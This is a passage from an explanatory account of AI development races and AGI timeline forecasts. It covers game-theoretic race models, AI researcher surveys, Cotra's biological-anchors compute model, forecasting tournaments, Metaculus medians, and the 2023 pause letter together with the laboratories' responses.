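Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team has less to lose by cutting safety. Lower safety hurts a team only if it wins, and with five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time. But a small cut in safety still raises a team's chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams.

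Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak can compete only by taking risks, and a stronger team has to allow for that. When every team's capability is public, the size of the lead determines how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up could then win with a safety level just under 0.2, and at full enmity even a 20% chance of success is better than letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could not win even with no precautions. With five teams, the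 gap between the top two is on average half as large as with two, so the leader can take only about half as many precautions.

These patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the danger, because the winner is unlikely to be a weak, desperate team.

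On this reasoning, Musk's advice to overestimate competitors is dangerous. A leader that is 0.6 ahead but believes it is 0.2 ahead will take a third of the precautions it could take and still win. Publishing how close two laboratories are could also make both less careful. But nobody can check that both are keeping to a joint pause without some of that information, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

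Founding OpenAI looks like a mistake in this model, because a lone team has nobody to beat and takes every precaution, so adding a rival can only do harm. The founders would probably answer that the model leaves out both of their fears. All the teams in it dislike disaster equally and understand the risks equally well, so none of them can be the careless Google that Musk had in mind. A lone winner whose AI works also counts as a success in the model, even if the winner uses it to rule everyone else.

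The Charter's clause does better, at least with two teams, because the leader can be completely safe if the runner-up promises to stop. One company's promise helps much less when many teams are racing. In a race between five teams that know one another's capabilities, removing one at random lowers the chance of disaster only from 67% to 61%, because the other four are still racing.

The model also treats every precaution as a handicap. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that some safety work makes a system more effective in the real world, and another wanted to add a government regulator. Both changes would make the results less bleak. Armstrong and colleagues list other simplifications, including that every team has the same enmity toward every other and that capabilities are either perfectly known or completely unknown. The largest gap for AI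 timelines is that the whole race takes place in one move, with no near or distant goal, so the model cannot show whether a short timeline makes a race more dangerous.

### When the goal is near

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race in a way that accounts for its length. Two teams work toward "AI supremacy" in some field, and in each round they either take safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them is cheaper and faster.

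| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main examples |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | Rounds of safe work needed to reach the goal | 100 for a near goal, 1,000,000 for a distant one |
| *B* | Prize for getting there first | 10,000 |
| *b* | Income the teams share in each round | 4 |
| *c* | Cost of precautions in each round | 1 |
| *s* | Speed of an unsafe team, if a safe team's speed is 1 | 1.5 |
| *p*<sub>r</sub> | Chance that a team that always skips precautions has a disaster and loses everything | Varies |
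| *p*<sub>fo</sub> | Chance in each round that someone catches an unsafe team, which then earns nothing that round | Varies |

Han and colleagues simulated 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategy scores best. Some players always play safe, some never do, and conditional players start safe and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

The goal counts as near when *B*/*W*, the prize divided by the number of rounds it takes to win, is much larger than *b*. With 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round against an ordinary income of 4, so a team's payoff depends almost entirely on arriving first. If both teams are unsafe, they arrive 1.5 times as fast, which makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much per round, but they lose it all with probability *p*<sub>r</sub>. Both do better by being safe when that probability is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here.

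But each player chooses separately. An unsafe player takes the whole prize against a safe opponent and expects half against another unsafe one. A safe player expects half against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. Over the two cases combined, the unsafe player gets three times as much of the prize as the safe one, and gets it *s* times as fast. Safe play therefore spreads through the population only if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%.

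Between 33% and 78%, all the players would be better off if they all acted safely, but they gradually become reckless anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulation would help there. With five teams, the zone extends from 33% to 94%.

With a million rounds to go, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so the teams compete mainly for ordinary income. The result then depends on how likely an unsafe team is to get caught, not on speed. The formulas show that even when unsafe teams are never caught, conditional players hold their own against reckless ones whenever the chance of disaster is above 25%, compared with 78% when the goal is near. The threat to copy an opponent's carelessness works in a long race because many rounds of income are left to lose, whereas in a short race the careless team wins the prize before the threat can hurt it.

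This argument supports the claim that short timelines make races more dangerous. It also shows that whether the goal counts as near depends on the size of the prize as well as the time left. With an income of 4 a round, a prize of 10,000 outweighs that income until around 2,500 rounds, and a prize of 20,000 until about 5,000. A developer who believes that the winner will control the world should therefore act as though the goal were close, even if it is fairly far away.

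In the simulation everyone knows *W*. Real developers have only forecasts of it and act on them, so a mistaken short forecast could make them as reckless as a correct one. Han and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the goal is near or far, not exactly when it will be reached, but forecasters are often unsure whether it is near or far. The experts polled in 2026 took both possibilities seriously, and the model has no way of combining the two.

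Its advice on acceptable risk needs even more caution. When the chance of disaster is below 33%, Han and colleagues put the race in an "innovation zone", where skipping precautions is best for all the teams and regulation does harm. For a distant goal, they recommend encouraging teams to take some risks they would otherwise avoid. They also tested a version in which a disaster hits the other team too, and the thresholds for a near goal stayed the same, but the model never counts losses to people outside the race. A one-in-four chance of bankruptcy may be a sensible bet for a startup, but the same threshold would be wrong for a technology that might kill bystanders.

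### What makes cooperation easier

The teams in Armstrong's model cannot make agreements, and those in Han's can only copy each other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, examined in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) what would let competing companies keep up their safety standards together. They asked the companies to stop competing by neglecting safety, but not to stop competing altogether.

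A company in their analysis should cooperate if it expects to do better that way, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. Five things help:

- The company trusts the other to cooperate.
- It gains a lot if both cooperate.
- It loses little if it cooperates and the other doesn't.
- It gains little by cheating a company that cooperates.
- It suffers badly if neither cooperates.

An example with invented scores shows how trust and incentives work together. Suppose a company gets 3 if both companies are careful, 2.5 if it alone cuts corners, 1 if both do, and 0 if it alone is careful. It should then be careful only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Changing any one of the four scores by half a point in favor of cooperation, for example by fining a company that cuts corners alone so that its 2.5 becomes 2, lowers that threshold to one half. A small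 change can have a large effect because when one company has more reason to be careful, the other has more reason to expect it to be, and so more reason to be careful itself.

Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies don't generally race to the bottom on safety, although they too gain from reaching the market first, because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive. Companies can sometimes enforce safety partly by themselves. The organization that the American nuclear industry set up to inspect its own plants has a better reputation than the chemical industry's equivalent, perhaps because a government regulator can punish those who ignore it. AI companies in 2019 faced little pressure of either kind. Customers could not judge how safe a system was, and much of the harm could fall on people who had never bought it.

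Cooperation is harder when competitors are close, because a small betrayal is then enough to take the lead. Askell and colleagues mention the Charter's clause as one way for a company to avoid that situation. They also doubt that AI development has a finish line. It may be an endless contest to stay ahead, as in many industries, and companies that enter a market late often do better than those that opened it. In an endless contest, companies meet repeatedly, so they can build trust and punish cheating. If progress becomes extremely fast, the contest is more like a single round, and the problem that Han and colleagues found with a near goal returns.

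Their simplified analysis assumes that a company either cooperates or doesn't, that it does so on purpose, and that the other company can tell which it did. In practice, a laboratory might neglect safety without realizing it, and its competitors might argue for months about whether it had broken an agreement.

Askell and colleagues want companies to correct false beliefs about how far their interests conflict. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. They argued that such talk alone could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and they looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

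The invented scores show how this could happen. A company that needs to see a two-thirds chance of cooperation stops being careful if it keeps hearing that its rivals will never slow down. Its rivals notice and do the same, so the prediction comes true. An accurate warning that AGI is near can frighten developers into racing just as an exaggerated one can, but governments need accurate warnings to prepare, so this risk is not a good reason to keep quiet about short timelines. The claim that rivals cannot be persuaded deserves more suspicion, because people usually offer much less evidence for it than for their forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

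All of these models also take the number of teams and the distance to the goal as fixed before the race begins. Han and colleagues acknowledge that reckless behavior might change the distance, for instance if accidents set everyone back, and that talk about how close AGI is could change the outcome. They don't consider that fear of a rival might bring in money and shorten the race for everyone. OpenAI's founders added a team to the race because they were afraid of Google, then raised billions for fear of losing to it. Some OpenAI staff later left to found Anthropic, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry.

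## Expert surveys, computing-power models and forecasting platforms, 2016 to 2023

The race models of the 2010s took the distance to AGI as given, although nobody knew it. Between 2016 and 2023, forecasters tried to estimate it by polling thousands of AI researchers, calculating when developers could afford enough computing power, and asking people who were good at predicting other things. The computing-power calculation is the most relevant to the AI race because one of its inputs is how much money developers will spend.

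### Asking the researchers

Katja Grace, who had found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's data, has led four surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts. Her team writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, rather than choosing experts by reputation, and pays them to answer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, for which the team contacted 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences and received 352 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the next two surveys, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio covered the fourth in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

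| Survey | Recent authors from | Responses | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 conferences and journals | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates are those by which the researchers as a group saw a 50% chance. The team first reported the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2059, and later corrections to the data moved it by a year. The 2024 results were not published until September 2026, when they were more than eighteen months old. The analysis used 1,580 of the responses, because some invitations had gone to the wrong people.

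In 2023 the team told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. For HLMI, respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their forecasts are conditional.

Each respondent gives three points on a curve, for example the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, so that year isn't quite a typical respondent's answer. If one person were certain of 2030 and another of 2100, the average would stay at 50% between those years, even though neither person would have given a 50% chance for any of them.

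The way the team phrases the question also affects the forecasts. It asks half the respondents to name the year by which HLMI reaches a given probability, and the other half to give the probability of HLMI within a fixed period, such as the next ten or twenty years. Both formats are meant to produce the same probability curve, but in 2023 the first group put HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The team gives the two groups equal weight because nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

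With response rates this low, people with strong views about AGI might have answered more often. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, and that only about 10% had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The biases her team could measure suggest the published dates are slightly too late. People with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI eleven years sooner than everyone else, and they were less likely to respond. According to Portfolio, the 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but they may also have joined because they already believed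 in short timelines.

### Why 2047 and 2116

Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 on HLMI and 774 on the full automation of labor, so the 69-year gap that puzzled Todd doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. The team assigned people to the questions at random, so the gap must come mostly from the questions rather than from differences between the groups. The gap was more than sixty years in each of the first three surveys and 56 years in the fourth.

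Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, offer several explanations without choosing between them:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.
- People may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations, but not when they thought about tasks.
- They may have answered when machines would actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.
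- Before the question about all labor, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go.

The occupations respondents named count against some of these explanations. The largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56). Many respondents seem to have thought of jobs like their own, and not mainly of plumbers or of priests, whom Todd suggested.

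That makes the run of examples a more convincing explanation. "Every task" is abstract, while a familiar job brings to mind all the parts of it that no machine can yet do. The 2016 answers fit this explanation. Researchers who had studied in North America expected machines to be able to do every task in 74 years, but expected the job of AI researcher to be automated only in about 124 years.

The 2023 respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for all labor. This is some reason to prefer the HLMI date of 2047, though the estimates come from the same sample. Politicians can still quote the survey accurately in support of either urgency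 or patience, by choosing between 2047 and the 2116 date for all labor.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The HLMI date fell from 2060 to 2047 between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. The wider sample doesn't account for the fall, because respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the rest. Chance is also a poor explanation, because among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, a difference that large would arise by luck about once in ten thousand surveys.

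The researchers also dated 32 narrower tasks in both years, most of them less than ten years away. Those dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If respondents had simply decided that everything would take 10% less time, HLMI would have moved only to about 2056. They must have changed their minds about the later stages of progress, perhaps because it now seemed possible that language models would lead all the way to general intelligence. Some may just have been impressed by a chatbot, and the survey can't show whether the change was well founded.

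The time remaining until a forecast date also shrinks as years pass, regardless of AI progress. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) described the HLMI timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the time remaining had dropped from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. The 13-year fall is a change in the forecast date itself, so the time remaining shrank by more than 13 years.

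Forecasters who use all their evidence should not be able to guess which way their next revision will go. The HLMI date has fallen in every survey, which suggests that researchers react too slowly, but only two of the drops were large. Some of their forecasts for particular tasks were also too late. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027, and 80,000 Hours points out that it could do so by 2024 at the latest. But researchers were not always too cautious. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later. The date for full automation of labor also moved 28 years later before it moved 48 years earlier.

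The surveys are better evidence of what researchers believe than of when AGI will arrive. Researchers did not agree on slowing down even as their forecast dates moved nearer. In 2023 the team asked them what speed of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear of losing to a rival. In response, 35% wanted slower progress, 38% wanted faster progress and 27% liked the current speed. By the end of 2024, 34% wanted slower and 34% faster, and the share wanting "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. The race argument therefore can't be the only reason researchers don't favor a slowdown, because about two thirds of them would not have chosen one even if everybody had to take part.

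### Computing power and biological anchors

The 2023 respondents thought AI would have progressed least over the previous decade if the price of computing had fallen only half as fast. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had based a 2020 forecast on that price. The forecast was for transformative AI, meaning software that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is easier to reach than HLMI, because AI could transform the world while still needing people to do some of the work.

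The model works as follows:

1. Estimate how many calculations it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020.
2. For each later year, work out how much better algorithms reduce that number.
3. Estimate how many calculations a dollar will buy in that year.
4. Estimate how many dollars a developer will spend on one training run.
5. Find the first year in which the money buys enough calculations.

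Cotra called the model biological anchors because the estimates in step 1 come from biology. The lowest anchor is the number of calculations a human brain does between birth and adulthood, around 10<sup>24</sup>. The highest is the number done by all nervous systems in the history of evolution, around 10<sup>41</sup>. The anchors in between are estimates of the computing needed to train a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, so the result is a probability for each year rather than a single date.

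In one path through the model, using round numbers close to Cotra's, the AI does 10<sup>16</sup> calculations for each second of experience. It needs 10<sup>14</sup> examples to learn from, each lasting 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) before the AI finds out how well it has done. Multiplying these three numbers gives a requirement of 10<sup>33</sup> calculations.

| Input | Starting value | Doubling time | Value in 2041 |
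|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar | 10<sup>17</sup> in 2020 | 2.5 years | 3.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1 in 2020 | 3 years | 128 |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | 2 years | $256 billion |

In 2041 the developer can buy 256 billion × 3.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>30</sup>, calculations. Better algorithms make each one worth 128 calculations in 2020, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10<sup>33</sup>, just over the requirement. The total in 2040 is less than half the requirement, so the date on this path is 2041. This version leaves out Cotra's limits on how far chips and algorithms could improve.

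Hadshar, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to compare AI forecasts, reports that the full model gave about an 8% chance that developers could afford the computation by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra thought these figures were too high for the next few years, since data and testing could delay developers even if they had the money. She thought they were probably too low for the distant future, because by then somebody might have found a completely different route.

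### How competition moves the date

Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that, until it came to 1% of the US economy. That was a forecast of what developers would be willing to pay, and their willingness depends partly on their rivals. Changing only this input gives the following dates:

| Spending on the largest run after 2025 | If AI needs 10<sup>30</sup> calculations | If AI needs 10<sup>33</sup> calculations |
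|---|---|---|
| Stays at $1 billion | 2038 | 2052 |
| Doubles every two years | 2033 | 2041 |
| Doubles every year, up to 1% of US GDP | 2031 | 2040 |

Compared with no increase in spending, Cotra's path brings AI forward by five years in one column and eleven in the other. Doubling spending every year brings it forward another two years if AI is fairly close, but only one if it is further away. If the economy grows by 3% a year, spending that doubles annually reaches 1% of GDP by about 2033, and further progress then depends on cheaper chips and better algorithms.

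In this example, spending ten times as much money replaces about four and a half years of technical progress. A developer that raises ten times as much money because of a forecast of 2041 therefore makes that forecast wrong. If its rivals match the spending, they all reach AGI sooner and none gains a lead. An agreement to limit training runs would delay AGI, though the delay would shrink as chips improved. The model does not cover whether anyone would use the extra time for safety work.

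Cotra's figure for 2025 was about right for a single training run. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that xAI spent around $490 million on training Grok 4, which it released that July. But Cotra's growth rate looks too low. Doubling every two years means an increase of about 1.4-fold a year, whereas Epoch had found that the cost of the most expensive runs rose about 2.4-fold a year from 2016.

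Total investment has grown even more. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent just under $300 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, about 1% of US GDP, and early in 2026 they planned to spend roughly $500 billion that year. This spending covers much more than a single training run. The companies use much of the equipment to serve customers and run experiments, the chips last for several years, and some of the money has nothing to do with AI. Still, the three companies together were already spending as much in a year as Cotra's path allows for one training run in the early 2040s, and they can choose to use more of their chips for training.

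Cotra's forecast changes considerably with different assumptions about spending and other inputs. Hadshar reports that analysts kept Cotra's estimate of the computation needed but replaced other inputs with figures inferred from superforecasters' predictions in 2022. This lowered the chance that developers could afford that computation by 2050 from 46% to about 20%. But 80,000 Hours notes that events have disproved some of those superforecasters' predictions about the growth of training computation. The lower figure therefore deserves less weight now than in 2022.

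### Cotra's revisions and the objections

In 2022 Cotra moved the median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. One reason was that Cotra now considered an AI that could automate AI research to be enough, since it could help to build the rest. Cotra also now thought that an AI might learn long tasks without training on long examples. In the worked example, cutting the length of each training example from 1,000 seconds to one second reduces the requirement to 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and moves the date from 2041 to 2033. Cotra also gave more weight to the possibility that early successes would attract money and researchers, whereas the original model had assumed that both would follow fixed trends. In a published discussion in November 2023, Cotra gave a median of thirteen more years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, or about 2036.

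Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that evolution and engineers solve problems so differently that the brain's computation is almost no guide to what a machine needs. He compared the method to predicting that AGI will arrive when computers use as much electricity as a brain. Moravec's forecasts had also started from the brain's computing power, and matching it did not produce AGI. Cotra's range partly answers the objection, because it covers seventeen powers of ten and allows for machines that learn far less efficiently than people. But with a range that wide, the forecast depends heavily on how the possibilities within it are weighted, which is a matter of judgment.

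Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress has also held up poorly. She assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years, but Epoch AI's researchers later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. If that rate applied to everything a transformative AI has to learn, the worked path would end in about 2031 instead of 2041, a far larger change than the one from faster spending. The rate may not apply that broadly, because it was measured by how well models predict text.

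Many critics think that computing power will not be enough. Several teams in the 2022 forecasting tournament argued that deep learning has limits that only a new idea can overcome. The forecast date depends heavily on whether computing power is assumed to be enough. Grace and colleagues list a median of 2052 for biological anchors and a date after the year 3000 for a model based on how often researchers have important insights. Biological anchors is most useful for questions such as how a spending limit would change the date, since its estimate of when AGI will arrive is only as reliable as the guess in step 1.

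### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs the expert panel whose median date is 2050, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers. They forecast alone and in teams, and the organizers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. On one question they had to say when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists:

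| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only about thirty superforecasters and five AI experts answered this question. The two groups' views didn't converge over four months of discussion, and Hadshar reports that they disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

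The question is easy to settle by checking what Bostrom has said, but it makes the forecast partly about one philosopher's opinion. When the organizers surveyed participants afterwards, they defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or change the economy just as much. The superforecasters' median was then 13% by 2070, lower than their 20.5% for 2050, although the later date should have raised the probability if the two questions meant the same thing. The follow-up survey had more respondents and offered no rewards, but the drop mostly reflects the stricter definition.

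In a third version, participants forecast when a system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

The 1% forecast for 2030 offers little reassurance today, partly because forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Superforecasters also earned their record on short-term questions, where past rates of change are a good guide. Some teams gave more weight to seventy-five years of failed optimism about AI, and others to the models of the previous two years. One team wrote that war might halt AI progress but an arms race might speed it up.

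### Samotsvety and Metaculus

Three months later, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with an excellent record, gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. (80,000 Hours gives the first figure as about 28%.) It defined AGI as a system that could pass a hard Turing test against a person from the top 5% who could consult experts. Its 2030 figure is about thirty times the superforecasters' estimate for Bostrom's announcement by that year. The definitions differ, ChatGPT had come out in between, and Samotsvety's members had spent much more time on AI. They may therefore have known more, or the group may have formed around people who already took AGI seriously. Eli Lifland, one of its leaders, later joined the AI Futures Project, whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI preferable to a team of the best human researchers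 would probably arrive in 2027.

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Nearly 2,000 forecasts have gone into its main AGI question, which asks when developers will publicly announce a single system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it
- assemble a complicated model car from instructions, using robotic hardware
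- score at least 90% on average on a large set of exam questions, and at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The median has moved a long way, going by the values in 80,000 Hours, Hadshar's comparison and the journal version of the AI Impacts survey:

| When | Metaculus median for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2040 |
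| 2023 | 2039 |
| 2025 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |

In February 2026 the forecasters also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. Both dates had moved two years later over the previous year, so the forecast wait for AGI on this definition had grown by one year.

A shared, fixed question lets people follow opinion almost daily, which no survey of conference authors can do. But the crowd changes. If enthusiasts join and skeptics leave, the median falls although nobody has changed their mind. As 80,000 Hours argues, the criteria are also too hard in one way and too easy in another. An AI that could do every desk job would not count if it couldn't build the model car. A system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to manage a project for a month or have a new scientific idea. A company or government worried about automated AI research could therefore get its warning too late from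 this question, or get a false alarm. (The tournament's similar question replaced the car with the video game, so its 2060 is not directly comparable.)

### Agreement between the methods

Surveys, forecasting platforms and models of computing power all moved towards earlier dates, but they are not very independent of one another. Sarma and colleagues treat them as independent, and argue that the move is a stronger signal because it appears in all three. Yet in the 2022 tournament, teams cited Cotra's revision, the AI Impacts surveys and the falling Metaculus dates as reasons for shorter timelines, and one team thought it might be wise to defer to people who had studied the question longer. Everyone also saw ChatGPT at the same time, when it was released. One piece of good evidence or one shared mistake could therefore have moved all the dates.

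Comparing forecasts with results would be the best way to check them, but near-term results are not yet much help in judging AGI forecasts. Before 2025, participants in a forecasting survey predicted that year's benchmark scores and AI revenues. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their benchmark predictions were about right and their revenue predictions were too low. These results do not clearly favor short timelines, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected such AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The two groups had made similar predictions for 2025 despite disagreeing about later progress.

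## ChatGPT and the six-month pause that did not happen, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray. Google had a similar language model but had not yet released a chatbot built on it. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded by declaring a "code red". The Deccan Herald reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. The New York Times saw a presentation in which Google proposed faster ethics reviews and said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. Pichai later said in an interview that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, because the product still had a lot of problems (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s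 Gemini surges*).

Microsoft had invested about $3 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and in January 2023 it agreed to a further $10 billion deal. On February 7 it put an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing, and chief executive Satya Nadella announced that "a race starts today", as GeekWire reported. He said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Google presented its own chatbot, Bard, the same week, and a factual error in the promotional video cut the company's market value by more than $100 billion. Bove (2023) reports both the "dance" remark and the fall in Google's value in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*.

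Nadella was talking about a race for search, where Google had about 93% of the market and Bing about 3%. The companies competed for search users by training larger models and buying more chips, which is also how they hoped to reach AGI. Commercial competition can therefore bring AGI closer even if the executives have no view on when it will arrive.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In 2023 both of them brought their forecasts forward by decades:

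| Date | Scientist | Previous estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Hinton | "20 to 50 years" | "20 years or less" |
| May 1 to 3 | Hinton | "30 to 50 years or even longer" | "5 to 20 years but without much confidence" |
| July 25 | Bengio | "a few decades" to a century | "a few years to a couple of decades" |
| August 12 | Bengio | "decades to centuries" | "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence" |

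Hinton may have described his old view differently in May because he was then speaking of AI smarter than people, whereas in March he had been speaking of "general purpose AI". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* includes his May description. Bengio's milestone was AI that equals or beats humans on most cognitive tasks, as he defined it for a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023).

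In an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become smarter than people. He had just left Google to speak freely. He thought GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any person. It stored this knowledge in about a trillion connections, while the brain has a hundred trillion, so he suspected that its way of learning was better than the brain's. Many copies of a digital model can also be trained on different data and then share everything they have learned, which people cannot do.

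Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed, he recalled in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had believed that deliberate reasoning would require new ideas, but GPT-4 was visibly better at it than ChatGPT, probably because of little more than extra computing power and data. He and LeCun still thought something was missing, while Hinton thought researchers probably already had everything they needed.

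Neither man published a calculation, and Hinton's comparison with the brain is loose. Bengio's reason is stronger because he could name a specific expectation that had turned out wrong. His range runs from 2028 to 2043, so it is too early to judge. In October 2025 he expected major risks from AI in five to ten years, perhaps sooner, according to Fortune (2025). That is a different milestone, but the near end of his range was still five years away, as it had been in 2023.

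### The letter

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to start. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

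The institute described the laboratories as caught in an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". It argued that systems were already becoming competitive with humans at general tasks and that their makers could not reliably control them. It gave no date for AGI, so a reader who expected AGI in 2060 could still sign the letter.

The signers included Bengio, leading AI professor Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk, and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were false because people shared the letter online before the institute was ready to check names. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) covered the letter on March 29.

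Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He thought the hope of persuading the companies was "slim". He argued that since ChatGPT, the less cautious companies had been able to get ahead by lowering their standards. He suspected many people inside them wanted regulation that would bind everyone equally.

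### What the laboratories did instead

In April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 "and won't for some time", so for a while OpenAI may have been doing roughly what the letter asked, for its own reasons. Google did not pause. It merged its two main AI research groups in April and announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. When it unveiled Gemini in December, it said the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Anthropic and Meta both released new models in July, and days after the proposed six months ended, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

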